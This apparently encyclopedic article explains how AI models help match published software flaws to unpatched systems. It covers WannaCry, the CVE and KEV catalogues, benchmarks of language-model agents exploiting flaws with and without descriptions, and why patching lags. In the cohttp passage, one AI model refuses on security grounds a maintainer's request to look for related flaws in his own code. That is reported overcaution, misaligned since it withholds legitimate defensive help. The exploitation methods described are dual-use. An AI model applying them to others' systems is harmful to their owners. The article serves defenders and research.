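# AI and the matching of known security weaknesses to unpatched systems

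## What are known weaknesses, and what does it mean to match one to a target?

In computer security, a known weakness is a way into a system that someone has already described in public. It can be a flaw in a program, an unsafe setting, or a technique that attackers have used before. Matching means finding out which systems have which known weaknesses, and whether anyone could use them there. Attackers do this to break in, and defenders do it to find out what to repair. Discovery, by contrast, means finding a weakness that nobody has described before.

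Known weaknesses matter because fixes spread slowly. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to flaws that are already public but that only some users have fixed (*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, 2026). Matching these flaws to systems used to require trained people with enough time, using tools that each did part of the job. AI models can now read the public descriptions, examine systems and write code, so they could speed up the work for both attackers and defenders.

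### From discovery to repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software is designed to prevent, such as running commands on a stranger's machine. An exploit is a program or procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. A proof of concept only demonstrates that someone can trigger the flaw, and it may do no more than crash the program. Xiao and colleagues still count causing the crash among the hardest steps towards an exploit, because anyone who can do it on demand has found the flaw and understands what triggers it.

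A patch is the software maker's fix. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. Once someone discloses or fixes it, it becomes an N-day, where N is the number of days since then, and it remains one while any systems are still vulnerable. The patch gap is the time between the publication of a fix and its installation on a given system. Each machine running the software has its own patch gap, so an attacker only needs to find machines where the gap is long.

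A flaw in the part of Microsoft Windows that shares files over a network went through all these stages. The US National Security Agency knew of the flaw, had an exploit for it (EternalBlue), and kept both from Microsoft for more than five years. It warned the company after learning that someone had stolen its tools. Microsoft released the patch on 14 March 2017. The accompanying notice, Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017), warned that the most severe of the flaws fixed by the patch could let an attacker run code remotely by sending specially crafted messages to the file-sharing service. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the stolen exploit online.

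WannaCry struck on 12 May, 59 days after the fix was released. It was both ransomware, which locks a computer's files and demands payment, and a worm, which copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. *Investigation* (2017), by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, reports that the attack affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and locked 34 of them out of devices. It also infected 595 general practices. The health service counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,500.

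The attack exploited a known weakness. Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, for which the patch was available, and NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had sent out alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking trusts to install it. But the Department of Health had no formal way to check who had complied. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts on site before the attack and none had passed, but it had no power to order repairs. A minority of the problems involved Windows XP, which about 5% of the NHS's equipment still used and which Microsoft had stopped patching. Microsoft issued a fix for it the day after the attack began. The central bodies had a remedy for most machines but did not know which ones still needed it, which is a failure of matching as the term is used here.

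WannaCry's makers didn't need such a list, because the worm tried its exploit on the machines it could reach. Some machines were still unpatched even after the publicity, and on 27 June, 105 days after the fix was released, another attack, NotPetya, spread with the help of the same exploit.

### Where the public record describes weaknesses

Software flaws are the most systematically recorded weaknesses. Each disclosed vulnerability gets a number in a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). The Windows flaw behind WannaCry, for example, is CVE-2017-0144. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors the programme, and a research centre operated by the non-profit MITRE runs it. Many organisations assign the numbers, including software makers, open-source projects and research groups. According to CISA's guidance page, *Reducing the Significant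 Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a published entry must contain the number, a prose description and at least one public reference.

The catalogue is growing very fast. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset built from the CVE records, shows 17,223 new entries in November 2026, against 3,009 in November 2025. November 2025 was a quiet month, but even October 2025 had only 4,235. Epoch AI links the rise to AI models that find vulnerabilities by themselves, but warns that reporting habits differ a good deal between organisations. Every published flaw adds to the stock of weaknesses that others can match to unpatched systems.

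A CVE entry alone is often not enough for matching, which also requires knowing which products and versions have the flaw. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used to try to add these details to every entry in its National Vulnerability Database, but it gave up that goal on 15 April 2026 (NIST, 2026). Its staff had completed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. The database still lists every CVE, but NIST now adds severity scores and product lists only to those it considers most important, unless a user asks for more. For the rest, anyone matching by machine has to get the product details elsewhere, for instance from the software maker.

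Most CVE entries never feature in a known attack. CISA keeps a separate, much shorter list of those that have, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. To be listed, a vulnerability needs a CVE number, reliable evidence that an attacker has used it, and a clear remedy, usually an update. CISA does not accept scanning or a proof of concept as evidence of use, but it does accept a failed attempt, even one against a honeypot, a decoy that defenders set up to attract attackers. The catalogue held 1,484 entries at the end of 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries* (2026), and 1,814 in early December 2026, according to the tracking site 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines*. November 2026 brought more than nine times as many new CVE entries as the KEV catalogue has gathered since it opened in 2021. This comparison makes the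 remaining entries look more harmless than they are, because the catalogue omits attacks that nobody noticed or reported.

These records cover misconfigurations poorly. A misconfiguration is an unsafe setting, such as a default password that nobody changed or a control panel that anyone on the internet can open. The software may have no flaw, so its maker has nothing to patch, and one organisation's bad setting normally gets no CVE number. The public record does contain advice on safe settings, and an attacker can use it to work out the unsafe ones. WannaCry involved settings too. The National Audit Office found that NHS organisations could have protected themselves by managing the firewalls between their networks and the internet, whether or not they had installed the patch.

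The remaining kind of known weakness is a published attack technique, such as logging in with a stolen password. No single update removes such a technique, because it relies on actions that legitimate users also need to take. MITRE describes these techniques in a catalogue called ATT&CK, which it compiles from observed attacks. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the version released on 13 October 2026 has 227 techniques and 479 more specific sub-techniques for ordinary business networks, grouped under 15 "tactics", the aims an attacker has at different stages. Defenders use the catalogue to check which techniques they could detect or block. It describes attackers' behaviour and does not record which networks are vulnerable to which techniques.

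### Knowing, identifying, making it work

An attack that uses a known weakness has three steps. The attacker has to learn about the weakness, identify a system that has it, and exploit it on that system.

Famous flaws are easy to know about because the information is public. Knowing one of the thousands of others means reading its public entry or advisory closely enough to tell which versions it affects and under what conditions. The fix is another source of information. Xiao and colleagues call it a "roadmap to the bug" because comparing the software before and after the patch shows what the maker changed. Publishing a fix therefore helps people who install it but increases the risk for those who don't.

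To identify a target, an attacker needs to know that a system runs a version of the product that has the flaw. In March 2023 the maker of PaperCut, a program for managing printers, released a patch for a serious flaw. Attackers were using the flaw by mid-April, and CISA entered it in the KEV catalogue on 21 April. In their joint warning, *Malicious Actors Exploit CVE-2023-27350 in PaperCut MF and NG* (2023), the FBI and CISA reported that the education sector had about 68% of the PaperCut servers in the United States that were exposed to the internet, but added that these were not necessarily vulnerable. Outsiders can reach an exposed server, but it is vulnerable only if it also runs a version with the flaw. Counts of exposed systems, which often appear in security news, are therefore an upper limit on the number that a given flaw puts at risk from the internet, and the actual number can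 be far smaller.

Exploiting a weakness was traditionally the slow part, because someone with rare skill had to write an exploit and then get it to work on a real machine with its own settings and defences. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. For some flaws, language models have cut the writing to hours. Xiao and colleagues also point out that a campaign requires finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection, all of which take time and money. Once someone publishes a working exploit, as the Shadow Brokers did, others can use it without writing their own.

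Attackers can find vulnerable machines and exploit them in a single step. A worm that tries its exploit on every machine it can reach discovers which ones are vulnerable when the exploit works. This is crude and noisy, but the attacker doesn't need to find out beforehand which machines have been patched.

Defenders also have to know the weakness and identify the systems that have it. Their work differs from attackers' only afterwards, when they install the fix, change the setting or take the machine off the network. (Some also hire testers to attempt a break-in, to see whether a weakness is usable in practice.) In a directive of June 2026, CISA ordered US federal agencies to identify and tag every system they manage and every one that is publicly exposed, to keep their networks open to its scans, and to confirm their internet addresses every quarter. The agencies must then decide what to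 patch first based on whether the system is exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control it would give them. The directive thus requires agencies to do matching continuously, which is roughly what the NHS had no means of doing in the spring of 2017.

### What machines did before AI

Much of this work was automatic long before language models. Vulnerability scanners, in use since the 1990s, come with a large set of prepared checks. The scanner contacts each system on a list, or logs in to it, and compares the software versions and settings it finds with the checks. It then produces a report of probable matches, which is often very long. Some are false alarms. For example, a supplier may have repaired the flaw without changing the version number. People had to sort the real findings from the false ones, judge which were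 urgent, and arrange the repair. They also had to give the scanner the right list of systems, because it would not check a server they had forgotten to include.

The best-known collection of exploits is Metasploit, which the security researcher H. D. Moore started in 2003. It puts exploits by many contributors into a common format, so a user can select and run one instead of writing it. Professional testers and criminals both use it. Metasploit greatly reduced the skill needed to exploit a flaw, but only if a contributor had already covered that flaw. The user still had to choose an exploit that suited the target, diagnose any failures, and decide what to do once inside the system.

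Search engines for internet-connected devices followed in 2009. They contact addresses across the internet and store the replies, so a user can look up systems running a particular product without scanning for them. Defenders use them to find their own forgotten equipment. But a stored reply can be out of date and often does not show whether the device has the patch, so a person still had to work out whether an exposed device was vulnerable. Machines inside a private network do not appear in the results.

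People still had to do a good deal of reading and judgement to connect these tools. Someone had to read an advisory, work out what to check on particular systems, and use the results to choose an exploit or a repair. Worms could spread without that person. WannaCry identified, entered and infected machines without a human operator, but its makers had fixed its means of entry in advance. When the exploit failed on a patched computer, the worm could not look up what other weaknesses that computer might have and try one of those instead.

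## Is matching a different ability from discovering new weaknesses?

WannaCry's makers used a published exploit rather than finding a weakness themselves. Attacks like this are the main reason for treating matching as a separate ability. But the AI models that are best at using known weaknesses also tend to be good at finding new ones, so it is less clear that the distinction still matters.

### Two abilities or one?

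Matching and discovery start from different information. An attacker who works from a public advisory knows the product, the affected versions and usually the kind of mistake. Someone looking for a new flaw knows none of this and can't be sure one exists. So people can be good at one task without being good at the other. A Metasploit user can break into an unpatched server without knowing how to find a flaw, and a researcher who finds a flaw in a program's code may have no idea who runs that program.

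Matching also depends on breadth, whereas discovery depends on originality. A large organisation may run hundreds of programs and be late with a few updates, and an outsider can't know which. An attacker who can check for a thousand known weaknesses will usually get further than one who understands a single weakness deeply. A newly discovered flaw works against nearly everyone who runs the software, including those who install every update on the day it appears, until the maker learns of it and releases a fix. Matching mostly hurts owners who are slow to update, most of whom already had a fix available.

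The opposing argument is that both tasks draw on the same skill, reading code and predicting what it will do. Advisories are often terse, so to turn one into a working exploit, an attacker has to find the mistake in the program, work out what triggers it, and use the resulting misbehaviour to gain access. Discovering a new weakness takes much the same steps but involves searching more code. In a statement quoted in the blog post *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic attributes both to coding ability and describes models that surpass all but the most skilled people "at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". The statement concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which had by then found thousands of serious flaws. The same model built more exploits from published fixes than any other that Xiao and colleagues tested.

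A model's abilities to match known weaknesses and to discover new ones could improve together and still be at very different levels. The model might exploit most of the flaws described to it but almost none that it has to find itself. Researchers can test this by giving one model the same targets twice and changing only the information it gets. If the two abilities were always at the same level, a separate measure of matching would add little to a general measure of coding skill.

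### Experiments with and without the description

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Fang, Bindu and colleagues collected 15 published flaws in open-source software and rebuilt the vulnerable systems in an isolated environment. They described it in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (April 2024). ("One-day" is another name for what this reference calls an N-day.) Most of the flaws were in web applications, and the others included one in a Python package and one in software that keeps programs separate from each other. The agent was simple, with 91 lines of code around a language model and access to a web browser, web search and a command line.

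OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) in at least one of five attempts when given each flaw's public description. Single attempts succeeded 40% of the time. Nine other models exploited none, nor did two widely used open-source tools, ZAP and Metasploit, although the researchers could not run the tools on every flaw. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one flaw (7%).

Fang and colleagues concluded that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it, but another of their results complicates this. Without the description, GPT-4 identified the correct flaw in five of the 15 cases, but exploited only one of those flaws. If the description had only told the agent where to look, one would expect it to exploit more of the flaws it found by itself. The description must have helped with the exploiting as well.

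Within days, Chris Rohlf gave a likely reason in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most only a few lines long and all linked from the flaws' entries in the National Vulnerability Database. The agent could search the web, so with the description it could probably look up an exploit. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw, it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits included. He also objected that 15 flaws are a tiny sample of the thousands published each year, that most of them were simple, and that nobody could check the result because the researchers had released neither their code nor the agent's output.

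The sample is small, but a difference of 12 flaws out of 15 is too large to be luck. The selection of flaws is a bigger problem, because Fang and colleagues could only include flaws they managed to reproduce. Those are probably easier than average, so 87% is not an estimate for published flaws in general. Rohlf's point about public exploits undermines the claim that GPT-4 could write exploits from a description. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that GPT-4 could do matching, since real attackers can also search the web, and much of matching consists of finding an exploit and getting it to work on a particular system. Rohlf more or less agreed, describing the agent as an "intelligent scanner and crawler" and calling that a legitimate use.

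His wider doubt, that models could exploit anything without such help, applied to the models of the time. Since then, Xiao and colleagues' models have built exploits from Firefox patches without internet access or an advisory. Sean Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes two agents that built exploits for a flaw in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript. No public exploit existed for the flaw. The agents worked by reading the source code and by trial and error, and solved most of his challenges in under an hour.

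The 7% score without the description was also partly due to the design of the agent, which worked alone and had little ability to plan. It tended to stick to one type of attack, and it stopped after about 21 actions on average, compared with 24 when it had the description. A person who did not know where the flaw was would presumably search for longer. In *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, Bruce Schneier quotes the abstract of a 2024 follow-up, which attributes such poor results to difficulty exploring many possibilities and reports that teams of agents could exploit flaws that nobody had described to them.

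CVE-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, repeated the comparison on 40 critical flaws in web applications. Three kinds of agent, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o, attacked a working copy of each application with and without the description, and had five attempts at each. In the original results, the best score was 25% (ten tasks) with the description and 13% (five tasks) without it, a far smaller difference than Fang and colleagues had found. But AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, did better without descriptions, because it sometimes found an easier way in than the one described. In one application it broke in through the login form, although the listed flaw was on another page.

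AutoGPT's success shows a problem with comparing results with and without the description. CVE-Bench counted an attack as successful if it achieved one of eight results, such as logging in as an administrator, by any route. A real attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked either. But because an agent can succeed through a flaw other than the listed one, its success doesn't always show rediscovery when it lacks the description, or matching when it has it.

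The scores also depended on the grading. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an audit of tests for agents, used CVE-Bench to show how its checklist could make grading stricter. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a later study that used the same tasks, notes that the early version of CVE-Bench had faults, which its makers have since fixed. It reports lower scores for the original agents, 12.5% with the description and 10% without, a difference of one task out of 40. GPT-4o did badly in both conditions, so CVE-Bench provided little evidence in 2025 of how much the two abilities differed.

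The description did not make the work noticeably cheaper in either experiment. On CVE-Bench, the average cost per task ranged from $0.60 to $1.70 without it and from $0.70 to $1.70 with it. Agents that had the description seem to have spent the effort it saved them on investigating further.

Scoring the stages separately would be more informative. *AgentXploit* (2026) presents a benchmark of 72 published flaws in 12 projects that an agent can attempt in three modes. The agent has to only find the flaw, only exploit it using an accurate description, or do both without help. Separate scores would show whether an agent like GPT-4 in 2024 failed because it could not find the flaw or because it could not exploit it.

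### Models that also discover

The 2026 models have closed much of the gap on these tests. According to *CyberEvolver*, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on a set of 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 tasks without being given descriptions of the weaknesses. Descriptions could raise that score by at most ten points, so the benchmark can no longer show a large difference between strong models' performance with and without them, even if one exists.

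But the figure probably overstates discovery. The flaws in CVE-Bench became public in 2024, and a model released in 2026 may have read about them in training. If so, it could remember a flaw rather than discover it, even when the description is withheld. Fang and colleagues partly avoided this problem, because 11 of the 15 flaws they tested appeared after GPT-4's training data ended. Given the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited nine of those 11.

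Other evidence suggests that memory does not explain everything. *CWE-bench* (2026) asks agents to find and repair flaws in real software projects without being told what the flaws are or where. It covers 185 types of weakness, and its checks are meant to reject memorised fixes. The best single agent solved 198 of the 250 tasks (79%) within four tries. Three leading agents together solved 226, so each missed flaws that another caught. This weakens one argument for treating matching and discovery as separate abilities, because if several models with several tries each find more than the best one alone, discovery by machine also benefits from breadth.

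The thousands of new flaws found by Mythos Preview are even stronger evidence, since no model can have memorized a flaw that nobody has described. For a capable attacker with access to such a model, the lack of a public description is no longer the barrier it was for GPT-4 in 2024. Descriptions still matter because they help an attacker choose which of many programs is worth the effort, and weaker or cheaper models may still depend on them. But models' limitations can no longer be the main reason for treating matching separately.

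Matching is better distinguished from discovery by what happens after a flaw is found. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) relays an account from the maintainer of rclone, a program for copying files to online storage. The project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and then more than 40 in a single month, and about 75% of those had some substance. Each such flaw only has to be discovered once. After the fix is released, the flaw is an N-day, and anyone can use it without repeating the discovery. A model that finds flaws for a program's defenders therefore also creates more work for the people who run the program.

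### A test for the cases in between

Most attacks can be classified by asking whether the weakness was public at the time and whether the target's owner could have acted on it, for example by installing a fix, changing a setting or switching off the affected feature. The action has to be one the owner could reasonably have known to take. If both answers are yes, the attack counts as matching. If the weakness was not public, it counts as discovery. If the weakness was public but the owner had no practical remedy, the attack is still matching from the attacker's side, but it would be unfair to blame the owner for slow repairs.

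The test classifies attacks and does not measure how capable the attacker's model is. Suppose a model finds a flaw by itself, without using an advisory published a month earlier. This is a discovery in one sense, but the attack counts as matching because the owner could have prevented it by installing the update. Classifying it this way is useful to anyone who wants to know whether faster patching would have helped.

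One flaw from August 2026 shows where the test works well and where it works less well. The flaw was in cohttp, a library for building web servers in the programming language OCaml, and it could let visitors read files outside the folder that a server was sharing. Anil Madhavapeddy, who had to fix it, describes the case in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026). Claude Fable had found the flaw, and the report reached him privately through the trading firm Jane Street. According to OCaml's advisory, *OSEC-2026-16*, the report arrived on 11 August, the fix became publicly visible on 14 August, and the release containing it came out on 20 August.

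Before looking closely at the proposed fix, Madhavapeddy asked his agents to look for problems of the same general kind in the affected code. Claude Fable refused on security grounds. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek found several related issues, and his agent wrote an exploit that worked against a test server on his own machine in under a minute. He concluded that a rumour of a flaw is now enough for an attacker's agent to find it. If so, the usual practice of keeping the details secret until a fix is ready no longer protects users as it used to.

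His experience is a warning from someone who knows the code well, but it is thin evidence for that conclusion. He had received the actual report, so he knew which library and which kind of mistake to name in his hint to the agent. Most rumours would be vaguer. He also did not describe a run without the hint. An agent that looks for file-access mistakes in a library might find some even if nobody has reported one, in which case the rumour added little beyond a reason to look. Madhavapeddy cites the 87% and 7% success rates of Fang and colleagues in support, but the agent that reached 87% had the full public description and could usually have found a public exploit, while the 7% was measured without the description. Neither figure measures how well an agent would do with only a hint.

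A second case is a leak about flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Researchers at the security company Wiz had found the first of these flaws in August 2026 with the help of AI models. In October, after the leak and an early announcement, another company mistakenly published a video of its proof of concept working, which revealed limited details. According to an account that Willison quotes, the video helped others develop their own proofs of concept faster. The account doesn't specify how much of this was due to AI, or to the video rather than the leak.

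By the test, an attack on cohttp between 11 and 14 August would have been discovery, because nothing was public and the people running the library had no reason to act. But even a hint narrows the search, though less than a description does. The information available to an attacker can range from nothing, through a rumour or a bare fix, to a full advisory with a working exploit, and better models need less of it. The line between discovery and matching falls at publication because owners can start to respond then, but an attacker's work may have become much easier some time before.

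On 14 August the fix appeared in the project's public code. About ten minutes later, Madhavapeddy's website received requests that used the same kind of trick. He took this as a sign that automated systems watch public projects for security fixes. That is plausible, and the timing is striking, but it isn't proof, because web servers constantly receive attempts to exploit old flaws of this type. The requests also aren't evidence about rumours, because anyone could read the fix by then.

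Working out a flaw from its fix resembles discovery because there may be no written explanation of the flaw, but the search is much smaller. Under the test, publishing the fix counts as publishing the flaw, so an attack based on it counts as matching. For six days, though, the owners of affected servers had no release to install. A skilled owner could have copied the change by hand, but most would not have known about it. Larger projects also have a gap between publishing a fix and releasing it, with a median of 19 days for the Firefox patches that Xiao and colleagues studied. An attack during this gap needs only matching, but telling owners to patch faster would not prevent it. Preventing it is up to the people who decide when to publish a fix and when to release it.

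Some systems remained vulnerable after the release of 20 August. Debian, a free operating system, distributes its own packaged copies of thousands of programs and libraries, and its users normally get updates from Debian instead of from the original developers. Debian's *CVE 2026 82481*, its tracking page for the flaw, lists the copies in its current and older releases and in the version under development as vulnerable. The page links to the original fix but names no fixed package. Because the weakness is public and has a number in the CVE catalogue, an attack on one of these copies would be matching. An expert could protect the system by installing the new version directly, but someone who relies on Debian's updates would find nothing to install and might reasonably believe that the system was up to date.

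Library code that developers have copied into their own products is harder still to deal with. The advisory names the original library, but a customer may not know that the product contains any of that library's code, and so can't act on the published flaw. A scanner that compares product names and version numbers would miss the copy too. An AI model that can read the product's code could recognise the faulty lines, so the code-reading skill that helps it discover new weaknesses would also help with matching.

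Finding a known kind of mistake in code that isn't a copy of the flawed original counts as discovery. In June 2026, two months before the report about cohttp, JuliaLang's *JLSEC 2026 612* (2026) announced a fix for the same class of flaw in a separate web library, written for the programming language Julia. The report of the Julia flaw had come through Anthropic's programme for disclosing flaws to maintainers. Nothing suggests that the two cases are connected. The class of mistake was familiar to anyone in computer security, but the owner of an OCaml server could not have learned from the Julia flaw that there was anything to repair. Someone had to find and fix the flaw in each library separately. An attacker's model could still have read the Julia advisory in June and looked for similar mistakes elsewhere, but that would have been discovery that started from a public document.

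## Why do systems stay open after a fix is published?

A fix can be public before owners have anything to install, as happened with cohttp. Most fixes are delayed, first at the software's maker and then in every organisation that runs the software. During these delays, attackers can match the known weakness to systems that are still unpatched.

### How many fixes are missing

The most widely used figures come from the American telecoms company Verizon, which collects incident records every year from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries and gives its period as 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025. Exploiting a vulnerability was the most common way in, at 31% of breaches, ahead of phishing at 16% and the abuse of passwords and other credentials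 at 13%. These percentages are based on 19,905 breaches, leaving out those caused by mistakes or by insiders misusing their access. The 31% includes zero-days, so prompt patching could not have prevented all of these break-ins.

Verizon also examined how well organisations patched the flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue. In 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. According to the security company Zafran's *Patches take weeks. Exploits take hours* (2026), Verizon's records cover more than 13,000 organisations, and the share of flaws left entirely unfixed rose from 12% to 16%. The remaining 58% were fixed on some machines but not others. The 43-day median presumably leaves out the roughly three-quarters of flaws that organisations didn't finish fixing, so the usual wait was longer.

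Qualys, which supplied much of this data, counts each flaw on each machine as a separate case in *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026). By that count, the median time from detection to repair was 9 days in both 2024 and 2025. The median for whole organisations can be longer, because a single machine that is hard to restart can keep an organisation from finishing. Even by Qualys' count, 35% of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% the year before, and 9% were still open after a year. Qualys' customers are probably better than average at patching, since they pay for scanning.

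Organisations closed 68% more cases in 2025 than in 2024, but the number of cases grew by 78%. Some of that growth may only mean that Qualys was watching more machines. But Verizon found a similar trend. The typical organisation had 16 KEV flaws to patch, up from 11. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* reports that Verizon blames the worse results on the growing number of flaws, and that the data predate the surge in AI vulnerability research.

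The number of fixes has grown much faster since then. Microsoft fixed 1,093 flaws in November 2026, compared with about 100 a month a year earlier, and credits AI with helping to find them, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). Attackers were known to be using only one of these flaws. A Windows update installs many fixes together, so owners don't have ten times as many updates to install, but each update now changes more code that could break something.

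### Waiting for the release and the rollout

Mozilla develops the Firefox browser in public. Xiao and colleagues studied 18 fixes to its JavaScript engine and measured a median of 19 days between fix and release. They chose Firefox partly because it is close to the best case for defenders. It downloads updates automatically, and the user only has to restart it. Mozilla recently moved small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule, which should shorten the wait, although each fix still needs testing before release.

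Windows source code is private, so attackers normally can't study a fix until Microsoft releases it, usually on the second Tuesday of the month. The most urgent fixes come out sooner. The regular schedule lets owners plan their testing and restarts, but attackers can plan around it too.

Many organisations then use a staged rollout, installing the update on a few machines first so that any fault shows up before the rest are updated. Microsoft's Windows Autopatch service does this for organisations with many computers. Microsoft's *Windows update policies* describes an older version of the default settings, in which Autopatch delays security updates by zero, one, six and nine days for four successive groups. Microsoft may pause the release altogether if it detects a significant problem, according to its *Windows quality updates*.

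According to Xiao and colleagues, Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's enrolled devices. That is much faster than Verizon's 43 days, but the comparison overstates Autopatch's advantage, because Verizon measures the time until an organisation has finished patching, and the last 10% of machines are likely to be the slowest. Many Windows fixes take effect only after a restart, which Autopatch doesn't force until day 11, so a computer can have the patch and still be vulnerable for several days.

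Part of this wait is avoidable. In *Securing devices faster with hotpatch updates on by default*, Tulip (2026) of Microsoft announces that from May 2026 Autopatch will by default install "hotpatches", which take effect without a restart, on eligible devices. Four companies with 30,000 to 70,000 devices each told Microsoft that they had patched 90% of their devices in half the time without changing their policies. If so, about half of their delay had come from waiting for restarts rather than from caution. Microsoft chose which companies to ask, so others may gain less.

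### Waiting for the owner

Owners have good reason to test an update before they install it everywhere, because it may break a program they depend on and can do more damage than most attacks. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Owners also have to schedule updates to servers, which usually can't serve anyone while they restart.

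But most of the delay doesn't seem to arise during testing. The most detailed study of the question, *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues, 2022), followed 132 delayed patching tasks over more than four years. An Australian state's health agency had hired an American multinational to patch its 1,500 servers, and staff from both sides met regularly to review the tasks. Most delays occurred during installation, after testing, and the most common cause was coordination between the people involved.

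Replacing an outdated web browser on some of the servers was planned to take a week and took nearly 11 months. More than two months after someone raised the task, a price quote was waiting for one team's approval, and six weeks later an employee still had to confirm that the approval had come through. Another one-week task, installing missing service packs, took a year. Service packs are older bundles of updates that many newer patches require. Dissanayake and colleagues selected tasks that were already late, so their study can't show how often patching is late. The arrangement with an outside contractor probably also needed more coordination than most. Even so, a faster test or a better patch would have done little to speed up the browser replacement.

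How quickly organisations install a fix depends heavily on the type of machine. Qualys examined 52 well-documented KEV flaws and found that organisations usually patched laptops and other user devices in under 14 days. The median was 232 days for a flaw in the software that runs Cisco's network equipment and 125 days for one in Oracle's WebLogic, which runs business applications. Qualys attributes the difference to downtime, manual updates and the limited periods when staff may make changes. Qualys sells automated patching, so it benefits from this explanation, but other data are consistent with it. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) lists software that runs several virtual computers on one machine among the products that owners most often leave unpatched. Restarting such a machine can interrupt everything that runs on it. An older study, Cyentia's *Prioritization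 to Prediction, Vol. 3*, found that organisations fixed Microsoft's products 15 times faster than those of Oracle, HP or IBM, and linked the difference to automated and scheduled updates.

More warning doesn't necessarily help. Attackers first used the WebLogic flaw 71 days after its disclosure, which should have been enough time for most owners to fix it. But organisations took an average of 242 days, nearly twice the median, because a minority of machines took far longer than the rest.

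Some of the machines that take longest to patch are ones that nobody looks after. Qualys mentions forgotten servers, laptops that rarely connect to the office network, and "shadow IT", which is equipment and services that staff set up without telling the IT department. Nobody schedules updates for a server that is missing from the inventory. The owner's scanners may miss it too, so the true number of open systems is probably higher than Qualys' and Verizon's figures. An attacker can still find such a server by scanning the internet.

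Some systems stay open even after a scanner has found the weakness. Qualys tracked detected cases of weaknesses listed in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog in 2025. Of these, 9.7% were open 280 days after the listing and 9.0% were still open 84 days later, so repairs had almost stopped. Qualys' explanations include unclear ownership, old system designs and machines too important to interrupt.

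### Systems that cannot have the fix soon, or at all

Even diligent owners of some systems have to wait to install a fix. Xiao and colleagues name industrial control systems, medical devices and "internet of things" devices (everyday equipment with a network connection). Many of these have fixed maintenance periods, guarantees that they will keep running, or firmware (built-in software) that only the manufacturer can update. A factory that stops its machines once a year may have to wait months to install a patch. If a device's firmware is locked, a fix for a flaw in a shared library doesn't help the owner until the manufacturer includes it in an update for that device.

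Owners of such equipment also want as few changes as possible. Microsoft's *Keeping Windows 10 devices up to date with Microsoft Intune and Windows Update for Business* describes a separate version of Windows for cash machines and for computers that control medical devices. This version gets security fixes but not the regular feature updates, since these machines typically do only one job. Owners can therefore keep a system stable and still patch it, but someone has to install the fixes and accept the interruption.

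Products that their makers no longer support are at greater risk, because new versions often reuse old code, and a fix for the current version can reveal a flaw in an older one that the maker no longer fixes. The old system then stays open until its owner replaces it or disconnects it from the network. Makers often stop releasing fixes more for commercial reasons than technical ones. Microsoft, for example, released a fix for Windows XP during the WannaCry attack, after it had stopped supporting the system. If the maker has gone out of business, there may be nobody left who can write a fix. Owners may also be unable to afford a replacement, especially if the old system controls a machine that would otherwise last for many more years.

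### Settings that need no patch

Only some of these delays protect users. Testing and staged rollouts do so by catching faulty updates. Restarts, missing service packs and locked firmware are technical obstacles. Other delays occur because patching takes time and money or interrupts service. These include delays due to approvals, limited staff time, downtime and the price of new equipment. Incomplete inventories belong in this group too, since keeping a good inventory takes work. The maker's release schedule allows time for testing but can also leave a finished fix waiting for its release date.

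Most of the technical and protective reasons for delay don't apply to misconfigurations. The owner of a control panel with a default password doesn't have to wait for a release or risk installing faulty code. If these reasons were the main causes of delay, owners would correct unsafe settings quickly.

Verizon's figures on cloud accounts held by companies' suppliers suggest that removing the wait for a patch does not always get weaknesses fixed quickly. Many of these accounts lacked multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, or had it set up badly. The suppliers resolved half of these findings within a month, but only 23% of suppliers resolved all of theirs. Half of the findings on weak passwords and badly set permissions took almost eight months to resolve, far longer than a KEV flaw typically takes to fix fully. The comparison is loose, because KEV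 flaws get more attention than most and a company may be unable to change its supplier's settings even when it can see they are unsafe.

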